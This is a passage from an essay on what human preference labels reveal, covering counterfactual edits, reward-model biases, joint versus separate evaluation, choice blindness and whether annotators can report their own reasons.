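Imperfect rewriting can also make a real factor fail the test. Suppose a factor is worth 0.3 points and the rewriter's general polishing adds 0.5 to any response it edits. Adding the factor to the loser raises the score by 0.8, so the factor passes. Removing it from the winner should lower the score but instead raises it by 0.2 (−0.3 + 0.5), so the factor fails. Rewriting twice would recover the 0.3, but He and colleagues compare each edited response with the original.

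A factor may fail the test even when the rewriting is perfect, because its effect depends on the rest of the response. For example, directness may help the egg answer that gives the right time, but moving "nine minutes" to the first line of the other answer would make the mistake easier to see and might lower the score. Directness would then fail one test even though it had helped the winner. So 48.4% could overestimate or underestimate the share of factors that were right. The gap between 48.4% and 91.6% still matters, because it consists largely of factors that describe the winner correctly but have no demonstrated effect on its score.

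### When either merit would have been enough

A test that looks only for flips can also miss differences that contributed to the choice. Suppose the egg answer's brevity and its correct time each add 2 to its lead over the other answer, while the other answer's advice on altitude subtracts 1.

| Version of A | A's lead | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Short, right time | 3 | 0.95 |
| Long, right time | 1 | 0.73 |
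| Short, wrong time | 1 | 0.73 |
| Long, wrong time | −1 | 0.27 |

A's brevity and its cooking time are each enough to keep it ahead. Lengthening A doesn't flip the preference, and neither does changing the cooking time, so a flip test that changes one feature at a time would find that neither mattered, even though together they account for A's whole lead. Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined. Good responses tend to have several merits at once, so the problem could be common where one response is much better than the other.

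Graded scores solve this version of the problem, since each edit lowers A's lead by 2. The tests in *RewardExplainer* have this advantage because they need only a change in the score. Jiang and colleagues list the issue as a limitation because their semifactuals include both edits that brought the winner's score close to the loser's and edits that raised it. People don't give graded scores when they pick a response, but repeated labels can serve the same purpose. The share choosing A would fall from about 95% to 73% after either edit, and 50 annotators per version would usually be enough to detect that drop.

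Neither remedy works if either merit is enough on its own. An annotator might be satisfied by an answer that is either short or correct, and gain nothing from having both. Removing one merit would then change neither the choice nor its probability. To detect their effect, a researcher would have to remove both, which means testing all four versions in the table.

Even four versions would not reveal the annotator's motivating reason. One annotator might check the cooking time first and consider length only when both times are wrong. Another might check length first and consider the time only when both answers are long. Both choose A in the first three rows and may choose B in the last. When A is short and correct, both have two reasons to choose it, but the first chooses it for its accuracy and the second for its brevity. This illustrates Davidson's distinction between having a reason and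 acting on it.

### From reward models to people

Reward models scored all the edits described so far, and no annotator saw them. Such edits can help explain a reward model's scores, but they can be badly misleading as evidence of why annotators made their choices. For example, a reward model trained on the 100 pairs at the start of this section might well learn to reward length, since length is easy to detect and predicts 80% of the labels. Counterfactual rewrites would then correctly show that length causes the model's scores, even though none of the annotators chose an answer for its length.

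In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people on the same edited pairs. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. They used the double-rewriting method, so both versions in a pair had been through the rewriter. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Anyone relying on the reward models would have wrongly concluded that people prefer longer answers. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Reward models and people favoured the flattering version about equally often, yet they disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs. They mostly agreed only on list formatting, where they disagreed on 12.6% of pairs.

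Part of this disagreement must be noise in the human judgments. The study scores agreement among annotators as 100% for a unanimous pair and 67% for a two-to-one split. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, whereas three people choosing by coin toss would average 75%, or a little less if some of them marked ties. The majority judgment about length on any single pair is therefore almost useless as evidence, but the overall preference for the shorter version, in about 59 of 89 pairs, is hard to explain by chance.

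The same study offers a rare comparison between natural and edited pairs. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response had jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. An extraction method would report a mild preference for jargon, but most people rejected it in the edited pairs. The results probably differ because technical language in ordinary responses tends to come with expertise or detail that annotators want, while the edit added only the language.

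That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts and annotators, and the edits were heavy-handed. In the sample given by Bharadwaj and colleagues, advice that exercise helps keep blood pressure healthy becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis", a phrase few natural responses would contain. Their sample edit for length adds details about jogging and stress hormones to one plain sentence about exercise, but in much stiffer prose, so people who rejected it may have disliked the prose rather than the length. For length, flattery and vagueness, the link with human choices was about the same in natural and edited pairs, so factors found in natural pairs are not always misleading.

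These experiments measure how people respond to a feature when little else differs. They don't show what decided an earlier choice between two natural responses. To find that out, researchers would have to lengthen the original winner and ask people to compare it with the original loser. Jiang and colleagues ran this kind of test on reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared each response only with another version of itself.

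### Tone and the errors people notice

Edits also reveal little about what people saw in a response. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to rate the overall quality of model outputs and another group to mark errors in them. They used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This could be because people care little about accuracy, or because the people giving overall scores hadn't noticed the errors, which take effort to check.

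A second experiment supports the explanation that people miss errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked some of the outputs for errors themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them when the output was assertive. Cautious outputs had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but more by the crowdworkers'. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), although the researchers say it is hard to tell which caused which.

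The cautious instruction changed more than one feature of the outputs. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and although the main analysis excludes refusals, the remaining cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. People's general impression of an output can also affect how they rate its errors. When the researchers showed people an output written for a different prompt, people marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

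Even so, the result suggests that assertiveness, like brevity, can cause a choice by making an answer seem to have another merit. A well-made edit would correctly show that assertiveness made the difference. But the annotator's reason would be accuracy, and they might well have chosen differently if they had known the confident answer was wrong.

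## How side-by-side comparison changes what people weigh

A factor can affect a choice because of how the options are presented. Annotators see two responses together, while people who use a chatbot usually read one answer at a time. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have found pairs of options that people rank one way when they compare them side by side and the opposite way when they judge each alone.

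### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students said what they would pay for each dictionary. The rest priced only one and didn't know the other existed. *Read the Sequences*, an online collection of essays on rationality, gives the average prices.

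| | Like new, 10,000 entries | Torn cover, 20,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Priced alone | $24 | $20 |
| Priced together | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the dictionaries when each was priced alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change from one format to the other almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001).

An extraction method given only the joint judgments would attribute the students' preference to the number of entries. That attribution would probably be causally correct, and "it has twice as many entries" may well have been the students' motivating reason. But anyone who used the number of entries to predict what students would pay for each dictionary when they saw it alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

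### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

According to Hsee's evaluability hypothesis, people who judge an option alone rely mainly on attributes they already know how to assess. For example, few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. A second option gives people something to compare the harder attributes with, so those attributes gain influence, sometimes enough to reverse the preference.

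How hard an attribute is to judge depends on what the person knows about it. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate a fictional university applicant from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Students who knew nothing about the range of scores gave her 5.13 on average if she had scored 1,100 and 5.84 if she had scored 1,400. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30.

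If comparison works by supplying missing information, supplying that information another way should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All 202 participants learned that lower distortion means better sound, but only some learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%.

| Knew the usual range? | Format | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
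|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Alone | $222 | $177 |

People who weren't given the range paid more for the better-sounding player only when they saw both players, but those who were given the range paid more for the better player in either format. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the players were the same and only the information changed.

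For preference pairs, the hypothesis predicts that annotators comparing responses side by side will give extra weight to qualities such as how fully a response covers a topic. A reader can hardly tell what a single answer left out, but a second answer may contain it. Refusals and rudeness are obvious in a single response, so comparison should add less to their influence. Hsee and colleagues quote a similar prediction about teaching. In several experiments, students gave higher ratings to slick lecturers with little substance than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. Herbert Marsh, who reviewed these experiments, suggested that students can judge expressiveness without a comparison but have no clear standard for content, and predicted that comparing lectures would make their ratings reflect content better. The same might be true of confident but thin chatbot answers.

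The hypothesis fits some features of responses better than others, because it depends on people knowing which direction is better, as they do with more dictionary entries or less distortion. But when the egg answers recommend six minutes and nine minutes, an annotator who sees both can infer only that at least one is wrong for a runny yolk. This might prompt them to check, which neither answer would have done alone. An annotator who doesn't check may judge by length or tone instead.

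### Differences that line up

Comparison also gives some kinds of difference more weight than others. *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) reviews evidence that people compare things by first matching their corresponding parts. An alignable difference is one where the options have different values on the same dimension, such as six minutes versus nine. A nonalignable difference is a feature of one option with no counterpart in the other. In the egg example, only response A says to put the egg in cold water, and only response B discusses altitude.

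How options line up can change which one people choose, even when the options' values stay the same. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose between two boxes of marbles, where each colour carried a prize or a loss. In the first version, the boxes had the same colours in the same proportions. One box paid more on green, lost less on blue and was otherwise identical, and everyone chose it. The second version kept the odds and the payoffs but merged some colours and relabelled others. A green marble now lost $10 in the better box and won $30 in the worse one. This time, 58% of people chose the worse box, apparently because they compared green with green.

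Texts are harder to match part by part than marbles, but headings and numbered lists encourage the same kind of matching. If two answers each give five numbered tips, an annotator may compare the first tip in one with the first tip in the other. The annotator might weigh the same tips differently if one answer presented them in a paragraph.

In a 1995 experiment, Markman and Medin asked participants to choose between video games and justify their choices. The justifications were more likely to mention alignable differences than nonalignable ones. One likely explanation is that alignable differences are easier to evaluate. If one game has ten levels and another has thirty, people can judge each number against the other, but if only one description mentions a feature, they have to judge that feature on its own.

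Comparing answers point by point puts a response with a unique insight at a disadvantage. The cold water in response A matters because an egg left in its own heat keeps cooking and the yolk may set. An annotator can compare the two answers on cooking time and length, but the other answer has no counterpart to the cold water. The annotator may therefore give the cold water too little weight or leave it out of a written justification. An extraction method would probably miss it too, because it is so rare.

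The evidence for this is mixed. Estes and Hasson (2004) challenged the view that alignable differences are more salient, and Jameson et al. (2005) responded with data supporting a different interpretation of Estes and Hasson's results. The video-game result also concerns people's justifications, which may not be their real reasons. It seems safest to conclude that side-by-side comparison puts unique features at a disadvantage, without assuming that annotators ignore them, since a striking insight in only one response could still decide the comparison.

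Having to justify a choice may affect what people choose. Several researchers have argued that when people are unsure which option they prefer, they look for a reason they can defend. One sign of this is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose one answer is accurate but long and another is short but vague. Adding a third answer that is as accurate as the first but even longer would give people an easy argument for the first, because it is clearly better than the third. Medin and colleagues report that Simonson found larger attraction effects among people who expected to justify their choices. The effect could matter in datasets where annotators see four responses at once, and perhaps also where they must write a justification, as in NVIDIA's.

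### Asking for the better response or the worse one

For most preference datasets, annotators are asked which response is better, and the other is treated as worse. Eldar Shafir's work in the early 1990s suggested that asking which is worse might not give the opposite answer. In one problem, two parents were competing for custody of a child. One had more good qualities and more bad qualities than the other, who was average in most respects. Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should not. Medin and colleagues report that both groups tended to pick the parent with more good and bad qualities. Shafir argued that people look for reasons to choose an option when they are choosing, and for reasons to reject one when they are rejecting.

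If this were reliable, the question in the annotation guidelines would partly determine the extracted factors. For example, one response might have a brilliant explanation and a serious mistake, while the other is dull but sound. Annotators asked which response is better would focus on the explanation and pick the first, and annotators asked which is worse would focus on the mistake and also pick the first. The first group's labels would suggest that people value insight, and the second group's that they value accuracy.

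Later attempts to replicate the effect have mostly failed. In 2018, the Many Labs 2 project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with large samples in many countries, did not reproduce the custody result. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues reran Shafir's eight original problems with about 1,000 people and found no consistent effect across them. The effect could still occur with some materials, including chatbot responses, but there is currently little reason to expect it.

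A different effect of the question is much better established. Medin and colleagues describe experiments in which people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and one with a low chance of a large win. People were roughly indifferent when choosing between them, but set a higher selling price on the bet with the large win. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the amounts of money. Hsee and colleagues therefore distinguish the scale on which people answer, such as a price or a choice, from whether they see the options together. In the dictionary experiment everyone named a price, so only seeing the dictionaries together or separately can explain the reversal. Studies that compare ratings with choices usually change both the scale and whether people see the options together.

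### Ratings against choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, made such a comparison with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7, and separately compared the same responses in pairs, choosing the better one or a tie. The researchers converted the scores into preferences, so a response scored 5 beat one scored 4. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the 500 pairs judged by people.

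Most of that figure comes from pairs where only one method produced a tie, so it is weaker evidence of a large format effect than it seems. The last column below shows the result expected if scores and choices were unrelated, calculated from how often each method gave each answer.

| Result | Observed | If scores and choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour the same response | 27.3% | 20% |
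| Both give a tie | 13.3% | 13% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% | 47% |
| They favour opposite responses | 14.2% | 20% |

Reversals make up 14.2% of the pairs, or about a third of those in which both methods picked a winner. Ties can occur without any change in values, because annotators gave many responses the top score of 7, and two responses with a 7 count as equal even if one is clearly better.

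More worryingly, scores and choices matched in just 40.6% of pairs, when about 33% would match by chance. Noise could account for much of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues found only 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. To isolate the effect of format, they would need to know how often people contradict themselves when they repeat the same task.

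The study offers some evidence that scoring and choosing differ systematically. The researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo score responses and choose between paired responses, then trained one reward model on each kind of label. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses and had people compare the picks with responses from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between responses, Alpaca's win rate rose by 11.2 points with the choice-trained model and 5.3 points with the score-trained model. When people scored responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. Random label noise wouldn't obviously give the choice-trained model an advantage only when people evaluate by choosing. The result held when the researchers converted the scores into pairs before training, so the training method alone probably doesn't explain it.

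It is much less clear what people weigh differently. According to the paper's abstract, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when choosing between pairs. The example discussed in the paper shows the opposite pattern: people who compared the responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The study shows that the format can matter, but not that comparison generally favours one kind of reason.

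Scores can also record that several answers are equally good, which a choice without a tie option cannot. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions, collected 25 human ratings per example and found that annotators often preferred different answers whose average ratings were similar.

### Distorted values or better information

Comparison may distort what people value. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price, one of which is ugly but sounds slightly better. In the shop, customers can hear the difference and may buy the ugly pair. At home they have nothing to compare it with, so they no longer notice the better sound, but they see the ugly speakers every day. Like the customer at home, a chatbot user usually has no second answer to compare. If annotators prefer the more thorough of two answers and users can't tell that a single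 answer is thorough, training on the labels may produce longer answers that users enjoy less.

The opposite conclusion is that comparison lets people act on values they already have but can't apply to an item on its own. A music student presumably cares much more about whether a dictionary contains the words they look up than about its cover. Hsee (1998) later found cases where separate judgments were plainly worse. People who saw only one set of dinnerware paid more for 24 intact pieces than for the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and some broken ones. People who saw both sets paid more for the larger one. It would be odd to say that comparison distorted their values here, since the larger set contained everything in the smaller one.

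Many cases are harder to classify. *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes one from a collection by Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 and has a clean record. People tend to favour the first when they compare the two, and the second when they judge each alone. Perhaps comparison helps voters see how much is at stake, or perhaps the larger number leads them to neglect a concern about character that they would endorse on reflection.

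Comparison might also push people towards what they think they should choose. In the first experiment to demonstrate these reversals, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. Seeing both options, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. Judging them one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Max Bazerman, who ran the study with two colleagues, later proposed that people want equality but think they should take the larger sum, and that comparison strengthens the second motive. An annotator might likewise choose the thorough answer out of duty but enjoy the short one more. Hsee and colleagues find Bazerman's explanation plausible for money and fairness, but object that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute people think they should favour, and that the explanation doesn't account for why information about the usual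 range can eliminate a reversal.

Researchers could test the role of range information in preference data by showing annotators several typical answers first, then having them judge new answers one at a time. If coverage mattered as much then as it does in pairs, comparison probably supplies information that people otherwise lack. But this result wouldn't completely rule out that comparison also distorts their judgment. The CD players and the loudspeakers both differ in audio distortion, and a person who understands what a figure of 0.003% means may still be unable to hear that distortion at home.

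Hsee and colleagues conclude that the better format depends on the goal. Comparison is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, and separate judgment may be better for finding the one people will most enjoy on its own. There is good reason to use comparison for the egg question, since the user wants a runny yolk and the wrong cooking time ruins it. Separate judgment may suit a bedtime story better, because the parent will read one version to a child who never hears the other.

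### Why agreement doesn't settle it

Higher agreement among annotators when they compare items does not by itself show that comparison gets closer to what they really value. Some of the best data on how comparison affects agreement comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition. They scored every painting from 1 to 5, then compared pairs of the same paintings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. All five experts in a genre agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers derived preferences from their scores.

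Some of this gap is unrelated to what the experts valued. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the strictest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and on a five-point scale many paintings get the same score. The experts also always scored first, so they already knew the paintings when they compared them. They spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on scores. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the familiarity problem. They found that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments, which makes quantity an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't control for the order of the tasks.

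Even a perfectly controlled gap would be compatible with both accounts of comparison, because a shared value and a shared bias can each make people's choices more alike. Suppose five annotators all care about accuracy but can't assess it in a single answer. Seeing two answers that contradict each other might lead all five to check the facts and choose the correct one. But if none of them checks and all five choose the longer answer because length is the easiest difference to see, agreement is also 100%.

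Confident wording could plausibly bias most annotators in the same way, since people overlook more factual errors in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. If most annotators mistake confidence for accuracy, they will agree with one another even when they are wrong, and someone would have to check the facts independently to find the errors.

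## Whether annotators' own explanations can serve as a check

A developer who wants to know whether accuracy or confident wording decided a choice could ask the annotator. Part of the Community Alignment dataset includes short explanations that annotators wrote for their choices. Movva and colleagues used these explanations to test their extracted features, and most of them matched. This seems to be good evidence that the extracted features are annotators' reasons, but only if annotators can explain their own choices accurately.

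### Matching features with written explanations

The researchers drew 5,000 random pairs. For each pair, they gave a language model the annotator's explanation and descriptions of the four most active features, meaning those on which the two responses differed most. The model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of these features. When the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive in the pair, the figure was 33.3%.

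In one match, an annotator liked a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the feature was the use of lists. In one mismatch, an annotator praised a plot outline for being the most structured, but the feature was about time management. The outline gave a running time for each part of the story, so the feature fitted the text but not the annotator's explanation.

The inactive features control for chance matches. Some explanations are vague enough to match almost anything, and the judging model may be lenient, but both problems would also raise the match rate for inactive features. If the features within each group matched independently and with equal probability, that probability would be about 21% for an active feature and 10% for an inactive one.

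Annotators saw up to four responses, so an explanation may be about a response outside the pair, which would produce false mismatches. The test can also overstate agreement, because Movva and colleagues told the judging model to ignore direction. If the feature is "does not discuss AI" and the annotator loved the discussion of AI, that counts as a match, even though the explanation contradicts the feature. Ignoring direction is still reasonable for testing whether features cover the topics people mention.

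A bigger weakness of the baseline is that inactive features often concern something neither response contains, such as spiritual reflections in a cycling route, so annotators have little reason to mention them. A feature is active because the two texts differ, whichever one the annotator chose. The test therefore shows that annotators write about how the responses differ, but someone who had only read the responses would probably do the same.

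### Stockings and a teacher's accent

Movva and colleagues were surprised by how high the match rate was, partly because psychologists have long doubted that people can describe their own reasoning. The classic source of that doubt is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson report a mock consumer survey that asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. According to *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge*, a philosophical paper on such cases, people instead gave reasons like the stockings' "knit, sheerness, and weave". A sincere explanation that has no basis in what happened is usually called confabulation.

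In another of their experiments, which is closer to what annotators do, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. His accent and appearance were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students said that disliking his accent and appearance had lowered their opinion of him, but the experiment suggests that their low opinion of him made them dislike his accent and appearance. Similarly, an annotator who already liked an answer might assume it was accurate, then give its accuracy as the reason for liking it.

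Nisbett and Wilson say that they mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. They add that they largely failed to do this, because their own predictions of what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Even so, a few chosen situations can't show how often people misreport their reasons in general. The stockings are also an unusual case because they didn't differ in quality, whereas most preference pairs contain many real differences.

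### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Later experiments used options that do differ. A Swedish team led by Petter Johansson showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. In the first experiment, which had 120 participants, people noticed 13% of the swaps immediately and 26% in all, according to *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013). In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson's team calls this choice blindness.

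In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for choices that had been swapped. They found very few differences using word frequencies and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning. An explanation of a real choice may still be true, but we can't tell from how it reads.

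Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference pairs. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

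Wu then had language models trace each justification to one of the two responses, and checked their classifications by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said the response was the wrong one | 9.0% |
| Content of the response they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Content of the response on the screen | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

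In one trial, a participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness, which can't have been the reason for the choice because the original answer didn't contain it. The vague justifications include "Good response. I like it", which would fit any response.

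Only 21% of the justifications clearly came from the wrong text, so the 91% figure is not the share of invented reasons. When a swap went undetected and the justification could be traced to one response, that response was more often the participant's original choice (69 cases against 42). One participant, for example, wrote that the answer went into more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true only of the original choice. Participants in these 69 cases evidently remembered something about the text they had chosen. They may also have remembered why they chose it, but people can remember a passage that wasn't the reason for their choice.

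Some people may also have noticed a swap and taken it for a glitch. Nine participants didn't object to any of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this doesn't matter for training, because annotation platforms collect only labels, and an annotator who notices but stays silent produces the same corrupted signal as one who doesn't notice. But real platforms don't swap responses, and participants in the experiment chose before the swap, so a false justification doesn't change their label. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about explanations than about labels.

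The figures may also not apply elsewhere. Professional annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so many of them may have had no strong preference to remember. The sample was also small, and language models did most of the classification.

### When both explanations come from the same text

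Suppose an annotator picks the one-line egg answer because it is on the left. When asked why, they reread it and write "short and to the point". An extraction method compares the two answers and reports "answers directly". The two explanations agree because both describe the same pair of texts, even though neither has anything to do with why the annotator chose that answer.

Movva and colleagues' test can't distinguish this kind of agreement from the kind that would support their features. Most of the gap between 60.4% and 33.3% might reflect annotators' real reasons, or very little of it might. A better baseline would come from people who had no part in the choice. Researchers could show them the same responses with the chosen one marked, ask them to write an explanation, and run the same matching test. If their explanations also matched 60% of the time, the annotators' explanations would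 add nothing as a check.

Asking for criteria before the choice would go further, and Wu recommends this for annotation generally. An annotator who writes "the right cooking time matters most" before seeing either egg answer can't have taken that reason from the texts. But writing it down will probably make them check the cooking time more carefully than usual. Accuracy would then be their real reason, but only because they were asked for criteria. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the same pairs to a second group who choose without stating criteria.

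We can also test an annotator's explanation by whether it predicts their later choices. Two annotators might both prefer the short, accurate egg answer to the long, inaccurate one, with one citing its brevity and the other its accuracy. They then choose between an answer that gives the right time in four paragraphs and one that gives the wrong time in one line. If both told the truth about their reasons, they should usually choose differently. If an annotator invented an explanation to suit the first pair, we have no particular reason to expect it to predict the second choice.

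It would be safer to collect an annotator's second choice before asking them to explain the first, because people may try to be consistent with what they have said. Wu cites research in which swapped choices of faces carried over into participants' later choices. Community Alignment has enough choices per person to try something similar with existing data. Zhang and colleagues report that its median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. A researcher could test whether an annotator's explanations from some conversations predict their choices in others better than explanations written by outsiders do.

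### What people can report about their choices

Some philosophers think the sceptical experiments test the wrong thing. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that much of the psychological literature confuses the reasons for which people act with other factors that influence them. On this view, people frequently report correctly which considerations they acted on, but are largely unaware of why those considerations seemed like reasons to them. For example, a shopper may really have chosen the stockings for their weave. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to how others have used the stockings study. It argues that introspection should tell people about the process of deciding, but that people in the study are faulted for not knowing the psychological causes of that process.

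This is a good reply to the stockings study. People were asked about the weave only after they had chosen, so the study can't show whether the weave had seemed finer to them beforehand. The reply doesn't help with the participant who praised the claim about brightness. The response they chose didn't contain that claim, so it was neither a cause of their choice nor a consideration they acted on. Sandis may be right that people often know their reasons, but researchers still need a way to tell when they do.

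Better questions might help. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 students and added a long interview after one of each student's three swapped choices. With the photograph face down, the interviewer asked the student to recall step by step how they had chosen, including which face they looked at first. The interviewer never asked why, because that tends to produce justifications. Students eventually detected the swap in 80% of these trials, compared with 33% of trials with an ordinary question.

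Those figures include people who recognised the swapped photograph only at the end of the session, in some cases after the researchers revealed the trick. Immediate detection rose from 10% to 32%. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped, though the researchers could check the recordings for hints about the faces. Even with a blind interviewer, the result would mainly be about memory. Spending half an hour recalling a face should make that face easier to recognise, whether or not the person learns why they liked it.

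The interviews took 17 to 45 minutes. At half an hour each, one interview for every sample in NVIDIA's dataset would take more than 20,000 hours. A quicker version would hide both responses before asking annotators for an explanation. That would keep them from copying a reason from the screen, though they could still invent one from memory.

The strongest evidence that people know what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices to estimate the weights that person had actually used, and compared these with the weights the person reported.

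The researchers also recruited observers to find out whether people had any special knowledge of themselves. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and guessed that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The table shows the average correlation with the fitted weights.

| Choices between | People's own reports | Observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

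A second study of homes, without observers, gave an average correlation of 0.86. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, they predicted 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people.

The study by Morris and colleagues included observers, which the test of written explanations lacks. The observers saw the same choices as the participants and had a financial incentive to get the weights right, yet they did clearly worse. The participants must therefore have had some information that their choices alone didn't reveal. Morris and colleagues think it was probably introspection, but they accept that people might instead have relied on general beliefs about themselves, such as that they would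 hate a small home, though experience with the type of choice didn't predict accuracy.

People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with 17% expected by chance. An annotator may therefore know that both accuracy and length mattered without knowing which one determined a particular choice.

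Annotators' choices are also harder to report on than choices from these tables. A table lists every attribute to consider, such as kitchen quality, and gives its value, but an annotator has to notice a factual error before it can count against a response. Someone who takes confidence for accuracy could report putting a high weight on accuracy, while a model fitted to their choices gives a high weight to confident wording. The report would be wrong about the cause but right about the motivating reason. The accuracy of people's reports also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted whose reports would be accurate.

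Their participants described a pattern across 100 choices, whereas a written explanation in a preference dataset covers only one. A developer could copy the more successful format by asking annotators, after a long batch, how much accuracy, length and tone had mattered overall. The answers could serve as a check on factors extracted from the same person's labels, with observers as the baseline. This would test claims about what usually influences an annotator, but provide little evidence about why they chose one particular response.

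### Labels without a settled preference

All these methods assume there is a reason to find. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first ask whether a label expresses a preference at all. Besides the person who gave the same greeting three very different ratings, they found many milder inconsistencies in PRISM. Ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of the 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 35.7%, though its prompts were less alike.

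One annotator in PluriHarms scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, the maximum, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, which suggests that inconsistency isn't just random. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

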